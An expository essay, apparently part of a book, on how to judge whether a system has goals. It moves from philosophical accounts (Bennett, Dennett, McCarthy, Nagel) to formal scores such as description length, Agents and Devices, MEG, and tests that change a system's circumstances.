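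Bennett defines a single mechanistic rule as one that connects one kind of sensory input with one kind of bodily movement, with at most a few adjustable quantities. A chameleon catching a fly with its tongue seems to want the fly. If we discover that the fly's distance triggers the tongue and the fly's position sets its direction, Bennett expects us to react with "so that's all it was." A predator is different if it gets food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many sights, smells and sounds. Those occasions have nothing in common except that the animal had evidence that something it could do would get it food. Knowing the goal also lets us make predictions we otherwise couldn't, such as that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow.

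Describing the storm by a goal fails for a more basic reason than it does for the thermostat. A generalization about the thermostat's goal is at least true, although the switching rule makes it unnecessary. The storm, however, never does something because that would take it east. Bennett contrasts the thermostat with a case like the storm, a vending machine described by the philosopher Ned Block that sells a Coke for a dime. After you put in a nickel, one more nickel will get you a Coke, and Block compared the machine's state at that point to wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does something because that would bring it a nickel.

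People sometimes justify talk of goals by saying that we don't know the mechanism. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, lists this as a possible justification but prefers one based on unity. The example of supercell storms supports his preference, since forecasters don't know why the storms turn when they do, and attributing goals to them doesn't help.

Donald Davidson, among others, objected to the unity condition. He took it to imply that an animal could stop counting as having goals just because we discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anybody has found it. A critic could then ask how we could ever be confident that there isn't one. Bennett's answer is that a single mechanism is unlikely when the behavior is varied, as when an animal uses many different muscles in response to many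 different senses.

Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies would not really be trying to catch them. Bennett accepts this if the creature always makes the same movement in response to the same stimulus, and he doubts many people would find it strange. But a creature that always makes the same movement can still count as trying to catch flies if it recognizes them by many different clues.

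A chess program raises another difficulty, because its code is in one sense a single mechanism that covers every move, just as the laws of physics cover everything a person does. Bennett can reply that chess positions differ in more than a few adjustable quantities, so "it runs its code" is not the kind of rule he had in mind. But he doesn't say how many quantities are too many. He treats the condition as a matter of degree: talk of goals is fully justified when thousands of mechanisms are involved and "so-so" in many intermediate cases. That seems reasonable, although two people could apply it to the same simple robot and disagree.

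### Thermostats as a limiting case

McCarthy, by contrast, gave the thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about anything else, not even whether the heat is on. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat and that they are of "modest intellectual benefit," but he maintained that attributing them is legitimate, partly to provoke people who thought it was just sloppy. The philosopher John Searle, one of the best-known critics of this view, calls it his all-time favorite among exaggerated claims for the computer in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

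McCarthy's more serious argument was that all thermostats share the beliefs and goal he attributes to them, but not a single mechanism. Some measure temperature with a bending metal strip, for example, and others with an electronic sensor. This sounds like Bennett's unity condition, applied to thermostats as a class instead of to each one individually.

However, a simpler description also fits all thermostats. A thermostat turns the heat on a little below the set temperature and off a little above it. This rule does not depend on how the device measures temperature, and it mentions no beliefs or desires. McCarthy's argument therefore shows that we need a description more general than a wiring diagram, but it does not show that the description has to include a goal.

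In his own house, for example, the upstairs was too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both thermostats were right, and the cause was a stuck valve. Beliefs gave him a convenient way to list possible faults, but he could have asked instead whether either thermostat was giving a wrong reading.

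Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest case of an intentional system, and he doesn't base much of his argument on it. He points out that it has no concept of heat, since the same control device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. At most, it believes that something is too high or too low. He then imagines giving it an eye that recognizes shivering people, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and more natural to suppose that its beliefs are about heat and this room. Real beliefs don't suddenly appear at any point in this series.

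The improved thermostat would also satisfy Bennett's condition, because it keeps the room warm in various ways and in response to various kinds of evidence, and no single switching rule covers all of that. The two philosophers therefore disagree mostly about the simplest device, which Dennett puts at the bottom of the scale and Bennett leaves off it. Bennett has the better case if the aim is prediction, since someone who knows the two switching temperatures can't predict the device any better by also knowing its goal. If the device could also buy fuel, we would have good reason to describe it by its goal.

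### What the Martian misses

If goals are useful only to observers who can't predict a system's behavior from physics alone, then whether something has goals might seem to depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett credits this problem to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians who could predict people as easily as engineers predict thermostats. The Martians see Wall Street as a cloud of particles, but they can calculate days in advance what ink marks will spell out the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anybody as a broker who wants to sell. This raises the question of whether people would have no beliefs or desires from the Martians' point of view.

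Dennett answers that the Martians would still miss something real. When a broker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have dialed with another finger or used other words, or a different person could have placed the order, and the market would have reacted in much the same way. The Martians could work out each of these alternatives separately, but they wouldn't know why the differences don't matter unless they saw them all as ways of ordering 500 shares. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

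One reply is that ordinary physical predictions also ignore detail. We can predict, without calculating its path, that a marble released anywhere inside a smooth bowl will come to rest at the bottom. A Martian who could only follow particles one step at a time would be as puzzled by our success as by the prediction that Mr. Gardner would arrive with a bottle of wine. But the marble has no goal, and gravity and friction are enough to explain where it stops. On this view, predicting from goals is continuous with predicting from physics, because both rely on patterns that hold despite differences in detail.

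This is a good reply to the story about the Martians. The story makes goals look more special than they are because its Martians use only the most laborious kind of physics. If they could also use rules such as "marbles roll downhill," they would recognize many patterns without attributing any goals.

The marble example does not show that the Martians could do without goals everywhere, and the unity condition helps to explain why. One simple rule about slopes covers every release of the marble. The broker, however, might telephone, send a message or ask a colleague to place the order, and these actions share no simple physical feature that distinguishes them from ordering lunch. To predict that they will all have the same effect on the market, the Martians have to group them by what they communicate. The marble and the broker may still lie on one continuous scale, with the partly improved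 thermostat somewhere between them.

### Seeing goals in moving shapes

People who see a storm turn aside may strongly feel that it is trying to get somewhere. Knowing how readily people form this impression helps us judge how far to trust it. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

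The first group of 34 students were told only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living beings, usually people and in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, and she and the smaller man escape from the larger one.

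Heider and Simmel told the 36 subjects in a second group to interpret the shapes as people. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. These numbers show how much people agree once they are looking for characters, but not how often they see characters unprompted.

The shapes had no goals, but Heider and Simmel did, and they had arranged the movements to look like chases and fights, so the viewers were arguably partly right. They also showed the film backward to a third group of 44, and all but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. Nobody had planned the action in that order, so these viewers were not just recovering the filmmakers' plot. However, Heider and Simmel also asked this group what kind of person each shape was, which weakens the result.

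In the first group, 33 of 34 people saw moving pieces of cardboard as living beings, so such an impression is weak evidence of real agents. Even if everybody who watched real agents had the same impression, it would favor real agents over cardboard by only about 34 to 33. This ratio applies only to things that move as suggestively as these shapes did. People would probably see fewer goals in aimless movement, so the impression would be better evidence for ruling that out, but Heider and Simmel had no film of aimless movement for comparison.

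The impression also depends on who is watching. Dartmouth's *Socialness Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2022) reports on research in which people disagreed about whether information was social. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features affect whether people see something as social, and that each person responds to those features in a distinctive and stable way. If two people watch the same moving shapes and only one sees a chase, the difference must come from the viewers.

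## Measuring which description predicts better

People disagree about which systems seem to have goals, so we need to compare descriptions without relying on anyone's impressions. We can predict the same behavior from a mechanistic description and from a goal, then measure how much information about the behavior each one leaves out. Dennett (1991) used this idea in *Real Patterns* to explain when a pattern is real, and other researchers have since used similar ideas to score goals.

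### Bars hidden in noise

Dennett's program printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so each picture had five black bars. The program also flipped some dots at random, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the noisiest, where nobody can see the bars.

To send somebody an exact copy of a picture, you can always list the color of every dot. This takes 900 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Dennett counts a picture as containing a real pattern if some exact description of it is shorter than this list, whether or not anybody has found that description. For the clearest picture, you could describe the bars and then list the dots that are exceptions by number. A number up to 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine exceptions take about 90 bits. Even with a few dozen more bits for the bars, this description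 is far shorter than the full list.

Listing the exceptions by number saves bits only when there are few. At 25% noise there are about 225, and their numbers would take some 2,250 bits, more than twice as many as the full list. A better code gives likely dots short labels and unlikely dots long ones. In the best code of this kind, a dot with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. At 25% noise, a dot that fits the bars takes 0.42 bits and a dot that doesn't takes 2 bits, so the whole picture takes about 730 bits instead of 900. At 10% noise it takes about 420, and at 50% the bars save nothing. A pattern can therefore be real even though it gets a quarter of the dots wrong, and the number of bits it saves measures how much it helps.

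The language of the description also has to be able to describe other pictures. Dennett considers a system that names the pictures A to F, so that sending "F" would reproduce the sixth one. The name is short only because the system covers six pictures, and a system that could name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long. Likewise, someone who watches an animal and then invents a word for exactly what it did has not found a pattern.

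An exact copy can also take more effort than the added accuracy justifies. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses the plain bars and accepts that he will be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in the errors and is wrong only 5% of the time, but he has to work much harder for each prediction. If they bet a dollar at even odds, Jones gains about 34 cents per bet on average and Brown gains 90, so Jones earns as much if he can make 2.6 bets for each of Brown's. Dennett sees no reason to call Jones's pattern an illusion. Scientists also give up some accuracy for easier calculation when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday problems.

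### A chess player made of cells

The savings can be much larger in the Game of Life, a simulation that the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on, keeps its state if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly, one tick at a time.

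Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an eater is a group that destroys a glider in four ticks. Predicting what gliders will do is much faster than updating every cell, but stray debris can spoil the prediction. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer from such parts. William Poundstone estimated that one design, which would also copy itself, would need about 10¹³ cells, enough to fill a screen 3 km across if each cell were a millimeter wide.

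Dennett imagines a machine built in the Game of Life that plays chess against itself. An observer who knows which gliders stand for which moves can work out White's best move and predict the gliders that will represent it. To get the same prediction from the Game of Life's rule, the observer would have to calculate, by Dennett's estimate, a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. That is around 10¹⁸ updates, which would take about thirty years at a billion updates a second. The chess prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine, but a person can make it in their head.

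The chess machine's behavior, unlike the bars, is completely determined by the rule of the Game of Life and a full list of the starting cells. For someone who has both, knowing the machine's goal saves calculation but no bits. It would save bits for someone who had seen only the moves so far. Scoring descriptions only by their length therefore misses the saved calculation, the benefit that makes Dennett's example striking.

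### A mouse in several mazes

Suppose we watch a mouse make 20 moves in each of several mazes, choosing among four directions each time. We know each maze's layout and where the cheese is. Recording a choice among four equally likely moves takes 2 bits, so listing the moves takes 40 bits per maze.

We could instead say that the mouse heads for the cheese. We would then have to write down a rule that turns this goal into moves, such as finding the shortest path and taking the next step along it, and we would have to correct the rule's mistakes. Under the minimum description length principle, which *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) summarizes, we choose the explanation with the smallest total:

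$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the rule} + \sum_{\text{moves}} \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{move} \mid \text{rule})}$$

Suppose the planning rule takes 100 bits to describe and predicts 90% of the moves, with the errors spread evenly over the other three directions. Each predicted move then takes 0.152 bits. Each of the other moves has probability 0.1/3, or about 0.033, and takes 4.907 bits. If the mouse makes 18 predicted moves and 2 others, the maze takes 18 × 0.152 + 2 × 4.907, or about 12.55 bits. Using the goal therefore saves 27.45 bits per maze, so it takes four mazes to make up for the 100 bits used to describe the rule.

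A list of the mouse's moves is an easy baseline to beat because it includes no hypothesis about the mouse. If the goal description predicts better than the list, the moves have some pattern, but that pattern may not be a goal.

For a fairer comparison, suppose that in these mazes a mouse can usually reach the cheese just by keeping the wall on its right. The rule "keep the wall on your right" then also predicts 90% of the moves, and it needs no map and no planning. If we can write it in 30 bits, the totals are:

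| Mazes watched | List of moves | "It heads for the cheese" | "It keeps the wall on its right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 112.55 | 42.55 |
| 3 | 120 | 137.65 | 67.65 |
| 4 | 160 | 150.20 | 80.20 |
| 10 | 400 | 225.50 | 155.50 |

The wall rule is the shortest description from the second maze on, and it is always 70 bits shorter than the goal. It is also the kind of single mechanistic rule that we should look for under Bennett's unity condition. However, the 70-bit gap doesn't grow with more mazes, so a small difference in accuracy can reverse it. If the wall rule predicted only 85% of the moves, it would need about 16.95 bits per maze, and the goal would be the shorter description from the sixteenth maze on.

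### Agents and devices

The result for the mouse changed when we considered another rival description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) made the comparison more systematic by using two families of descriptions. A device is a rule that maps what a system has sensed and done directly to what it will do next. An agent is a system that usually takes the best action for some goal.

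Every description in a family starts with a certain weight and assigns a probability to the observed actions. The family's own probability for those actions is the weighted average, $M_d$ for devices and $M_g$ for agents. A family that could fit anything gains little from this, because its weight is spread over many descriptions that predict badly. Orseau and colleagues start by treating the families as equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives:

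$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this by steering a yellow triangle through a small grid with walls and four balloons. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed any rate of mistakes. The device family could react only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ ways to assign one move to each.

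The calculation doesn't need to try all of these rules because it updates the probability of each move based on what the triangle has done so far. When a situation first comes up, each move gets probability 1/4. If the triangle goes left, left gets probability 2/5 the next time that situation comes up. The penalty for a device's rule therefore comes from poor early predictions, whereas the penalty for the mouse's rules was fixed.

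The table gives the cost of each path, converted to bits. The lower number in each row is the better description.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
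| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then went to the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so the straight path to the magenta balloon favors an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon favors an agent by about 98,000 to 1, although it took nearly twice as many steps as necessary. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. A longer path also has more steps on which the better description can gain an advantage.

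Orseau and colleagues admit that someone might describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls. They think it no longer seems to want this once we notice that it simply turns when there is a wall in front of it. They are probably right, but their test doesn't show this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals they allowed.

The random path shows a different problem, which is that the formula compares only the options it is given, like the calculation for the woman in the station. Neither family describes this path as well as a plain list of its 100 moves, which takes 200 bits, yet the formula still gives a device a probability of 0.92. If we had included pure chance as a third option with the same starting probability, it would have come out about 20 times as probable as a device.

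On the last path, the result depends on whether agents can switch goals. If each agent must keep the same goal throughout, describing the path as the work of an agent takes 132.9 bits, and the device description predicts the path much better. Orseau and colleagues, citing the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, also tried agents that switch goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. This reduced the total to 43.7 bits, and the agent description then predicted the path better than the device description.

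These experiments show that the method gives sensible answers for a handful of paths that the experimenters chose. The experimenters did not compare its answers with human judgments, though they suggest doing so.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that doesn't use a family of devices. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

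$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $U$ is the utility function that represents the supposed goal, and the sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for a decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the prediction from the goal, and the second scores a random guess. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages the difference over what the system does.

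To predict from the goal, we also need to know how competent the system is. For each level of average utility a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, to assume as little else as possible. For a single decision, this is the softmax rule we used for the chess player, where $\beta$ sets the level of competence. The formula then uses the $\beta$ that gives the best predictions of the system's behavior.

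Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and takes the side with the cheese 90% of the time. With the right $\beta$, the softmax rule also gives that side a probability of 0.9. Using logarithms to base 2, the rule's average score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. A random guess scores log₂ ½, or −1, so the difference is about 0.53 bits. The difference would be 1 bit for a mouse that always takes the side with the cheese, and 0 for one that chooses at random.

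A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behavior just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a system a negative score instead. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ cancels it out. The maximum score does grow with the number of options. A choice among 25 chess moves could score up to 4.64 bits, so we shouldn't compare raw scores from decisions with different numbers of options.

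The mouse in the mazes would have a MEG score of 27.45 bits a maze, provided the three directions that the goal didn't predict were always equally bad. This equals what the goal saved over a list of moves, before counting the 100 bits for the planning rule. The mouse would get the same score if it were only following the wall. We therefore can't use MEG to determine whether a mechanistic description is enough, because MEG compares the goal only with random choice.

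MacDermott and colleagues tested their score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it upward. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8, measured against the true reward. The scores use natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.44 bits. When the goal covered three squares, the best policy scored 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9.

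They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent. The scores stayed between 32 and 36 regardless of the goal's size. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the network could fit a narrower goal that included only those. With one goal square, the network's best score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. A search like this can miss the best utility function, so its score is only a lower bound.

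In another experiment, some of the agent's moves were random. At the lowest rate of randomness, 10%, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the neural network scored 26.1 for the same behavior. Under the softmax rule, an agent rarely makes disastrous mistakes, but a random step near a cliff can be disastrous. Fitting the rule to the falls probably meant modeling the agent as careless everywhere, which led to bad predictions of its sensible moves. Someone who tested only the true reward would find little sign that the agent had a goal.

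Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a series of examples. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so wandering at random looks the same as heading for it. This isn't a serious problem. No move serves that goal better than any other, so the formula gives a score of zero, which is correct when the behavior provides no evidence either way.

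Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. If that piece is the only food in the maze, all three goals get the same score. MEG also can't always separate an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by changing where it ends up, some goal about where it ends up scores at least as high as any goal about eating.

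Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice racing for one piece of cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. That seems right, but the fit is objective once we have specified the model and the behavior. We still need to know how much the result depends on our choice of model.

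### Which verdicts survive

The three scores make different choices about what to count.

| | Description length | Agents and devices | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for stating the goal | Length of the planning rule | The goal's share of the starting probability | None |
| Rivals to the goal | Any that somebody proposes | Rules that react to the last move and the cell in front | Random choice |
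| How agents make mistakes | Equally often in every wrong direction | Equally often in every wrong direction | More often when the mistake costs little |
| Charge for calculation | None | None in the experiments | None |

If we described the mouse in a programming language that already had a command for finding shortest paths, the goal rule might take 10 bits instead of 100. It would then be shorter than the 30-bit wall rule, even though the mouse hadn't changed. But switching between general-purpose languages can change a description's length only by a limited amount, because we can always add a translator, and the translator doesn't get longer as we watch more mazes. So the choice of language may decide between two descriptions that predict equally well, but if one predicts better, enough observations will favor it in any such language.

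The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If we thought beforehand that only one system in a thousand was an agent, the triangle's straight path to the magenta balloon would raise the probability that it is an agent to only about 0.49. The circular path favors a device by hundreds of millions to one, so hardly any reasonable starting probability would reverse that conclusion.

More observations don't help if we left out the right description. The test with the two balloons strongly favored the wrong description until it allowed for agents switching goals, and more paths of the same kind would only have strengthened the wrong result. We should therefore report which descriptions we compared, and be suspicious if a goal was compared only with random choice and rules that ignore most of what the system can sense.

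The amount of computation is the hardest thing to include. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version of their test in which the device family contains every possible program and shorter programs have more weight. In that version, we can turn any agent into a device by adding a program that does the planning, so the agent family's advantage can never exceed the length of that program. They suggest also giving less weight to slow programs. But the test doesn't count the computation agents use to plan, so with this change almost everything may look like an agent. They propose a penalty on agents to compensate, but its size seems arbitrary.

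Another way to account for calculation is to add one bit each time the running time doubles. On this scale, an observer of the chess machine who cut the work from 10¹⁸ steps to 10⁹ would reduce the total by only about 30 bits, even though the calculation would take one second instead of thirty years. A predictor who needs the answer before the next move should exclude any description that takes too long.

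*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether something is an agent always depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this, since their score depends on which variables we choose to measure. But when the aim is prediction, these choices are often not arbitrary. For example, a cat owner who wants to know where the mouse will come out has good reason to record its position and ignore its whiskers.

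Some researchers have changed what the score compares. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities, so an agent with poor abilities can still get the top score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges behavior by the agent's beliefs as well as the facts, as we had to do for the blindfold chess player.

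Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether we can interpret a system's internal states as beliefs that it updates correctly and acts on optimally. Their test doesn't compare predictions, so we don't have to choose rival descriptions. But we have to know exactly how the system works inside, and their definition excludes anything that reasons only approximately. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that behavior alone can distinguish agents from everything else, even in principle.

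Dennett thinks that two descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires could also predict equally well. Suppose Brown and Jones have different accounts of what their friend Ella believes and wants. Their predictions usually match but sometimes differ, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster. When they differ, each is sometimes right, and nothing indicates in advance who will be right next. Dennett concludes that the patterns they describe could be equally real, and that no deeper fact would make one account of Ella the correct one.

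We could predict Ella still better by using both accounts. If each man is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and they make their mistakes independently, either account alone leaves about 0.47 bits per question to fill in. Using both leaves only about 0.26, because when the two men agree, they are almost always right. But the combination isn't a third account of what Ella wants, because it doesn't attribute a single set of beliefs and desires to her.

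## Testing a supposed goal by changing the circumstances

When two descriptions predict a system's usual behavior about equally well, watching more of that behavior may never decide between them. In the last section's mazes, "it heads for the cheese" and "it keeps the wall on its right" each predicted 90% of the mouse's moves, and the wall rule stayed 70 bits ahead however long we watched. An experimenter can decide between the two much faster by moving the cheese.

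Suppose she puts the cheese where following the wall on the right would lead the mouse away from it. At a junction where the two descriptions disagree, the move toward the cheese has a probability of 0.9 under the goal description and 0.033 under the wall rule. Each such move favors the goal description by 27 to 1, or about 4.75 bits, so fifteen of them would outweigh the wall rule's lead. If the mouse keeps following the wall, the evidence against the goal description will grow just as quickly.

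### Why watching is weaker evidence

A system can do exactly what a goal would require without being sensitive to that goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plumber would, but if the pipe were wider, the plumber would fetch a bigger plug, while the rock would let the water past.

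Records of past behavior can even suggest the opposite of the truth. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a hypothetical scientist who studies heated houses without knowing that they have thermostats. In winter, gas use rises and falls while the indoor temperature hardly changes, so gas seems to have no effect on it. In summer, gas use drops sharply and the houses are warmer, so the scientist may conclude that burning gas cools them. Shutting off the gas on a cold day would correct this mistake within hours.

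We can use a supposed goal to predict how a system will respond to several kinds of change. If the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese, it should look for another route when we block its usual one, go to the new place when we move the cheese, and change the way it steps if stepping left begins to carry it to the right. A change is useful as a test only if the best rival mechanistic explanation predicts something different. The mouse also needs a chance to learn about the change, because it may run to where the cheese was yesterday even if it wants cheese as much as ever.

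New circumstances can also separate two goals that used to produce the same behavior. In Soares's example, aliens watching early humans might have thought the humans were trying to pass on as many of their genes as possible. When humans invented birth control, it became clear that they had wanted other things, such as sex and good company, which had usually led to children.

### From feedback to persistence

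Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, such as reaching an object. They admitted this was vague, so they singled out behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which the system uses its remaining distance from the goal to correct its course. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because it isn't moving toward any particular final state, and neither does a gun, because someone can just as well fire it at random. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

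"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives three examples of pursuit that we could not tell apart if the target always stayed still. A snake strikes too fast for its eyes to guide the strike, so it will miss if the frog jumps in time. An amoeba keeps following a moving source, but nothing suggests that it anticipates where the source is going. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be.

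A system that fails to reach a goal may still have that goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. If such a patient tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. He is still trying to drink, but he corrects each movement by too much.

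In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out another difficulty. A cat may crouch in front of an empty mouse hole, and then it can't be getting signals from a mouse. To predict how long the cat will wait, we need to consider what it believes, as we did for the blindfold chess player.

In *Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used a test that doesn't depend on feedback. He asked over what range of circumstances a system reaches its goal, and called the system plastic if it can get there by different chains of causes in different circumstances. He thought explanations by goals were most valuable when we know this range from experience and can't work it out from the mechanism. Ernest Nagel also emphasized persistence, which means that changes inside the system compensate for disturbances and keep it on course. When Mr. Gardner goes to bring home wine, he is plastic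 if he tries a second shop when the first is closed, and persistent if he steers back into his lane after a gust of wind.

Soares applies much the same test to machines. In what he calls the behaviorist sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from a wide range of starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. A blender that blends apples doesn't meet this condition. Soares adapts an example from Yudkowsky in which the blender spits out some oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. It would be reasonable to talk about that blender's goals, even if we had no idea how it worked. Soares uses this definition to argue that capable AI systems will come to want things, but we can accept the definition without accepting his argument.

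### The ball in the bowl

The standard objection to testing for a goal by changing the circumstances is that the test is too easy to pass. A ball in a bowl has no goal, yet it reaches the bottom from any starting point and rolls back if we push it up the side.

Nagel discussed cases like this in lectures published in 1977. He answered that a goal-directed system's corrections must be independent of the disturbances, meaning that either could occur without the other. When a ship turns left, the rudder of the torpedo chasing it could be in any position, and a guidance mechanism has to move the rudder to the correct one. But the ball's new position after we push it up the side of the bowl already determines the force that will bring it back.

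This captures a real difference, but it depends on which laws we include. If we include the laws that govern the torpedo's circuits, the ship's turn determines the rudder's position too. Nagel needs some reason to leave the circuits out when he asks what could have happened, and people could disagree about which laws to include.

A more practical reply is to choose an obstacle that the system can pass only by first moving away from its supposed goal. If we make a dent halfway up the bowl, a slow ball will roll into it and stay there, although a tiny climb would let it continue to the bottom. *The Road to Wanting* argues that if a rock on a mountainside kept changing course to avoid ravines where it would get stuck, we would start to describe it as wanting to reach the bottom. William James gave an earlier version in 1890. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet,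 they just press against the card. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon finds a way around or over it.

Running water is a harder case than the ball. A stream flows around rocks, and if we dam it, the water rises until it spills over, so someone could describe it as trying to reach the sea. We could test this by digging a side channel that starts more steeply than the old bed but ends in a pit. The water will pour into the pit, even though the old bed would have taken it to the sea. We can predict this from the slope and pressure at each point, and where the channel leads makes no difference until the pit fills up.

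### When the same action has a different effect

Blocking a route leaves the effect of each step unchanged. Kenton and colleagues use a more demanding change to define an agent. They count a system as an agent if it would switch to another policy when its actions began to have different effects. Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

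If the mouse steps right, it can get the cheese by going where it meant to or by slipping:

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

A mouse that wants cheese should step right, because stepping left gives it only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. In the diagram, an arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

```
choice ----------> position ----------> gets the cheese?
   ^                   ^                       ^
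   |                   |                       |
mouse's rule     slippery ice         place of the cheese
   ^    ^              |                       |
   |    +--------------+                       |
   +-------------------------------------------+
```

The top row shows what happens on a single run. The row below shows what stays the same from run to run, which is how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is, and how often the cheese is on each side. The two arrows that lead back to the mouse's rule are evidence of a goal, because they mean the mouse chooses differently when the ice or the place of the cheese changes. For a rock in the middle square, we would have to leave those two arrows out.

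To find out whether the arrows belong there, we change one thing at a time and give the mouse enough runs to get used to each change. This table gives the best choice in several cases.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after stepping right | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
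| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |
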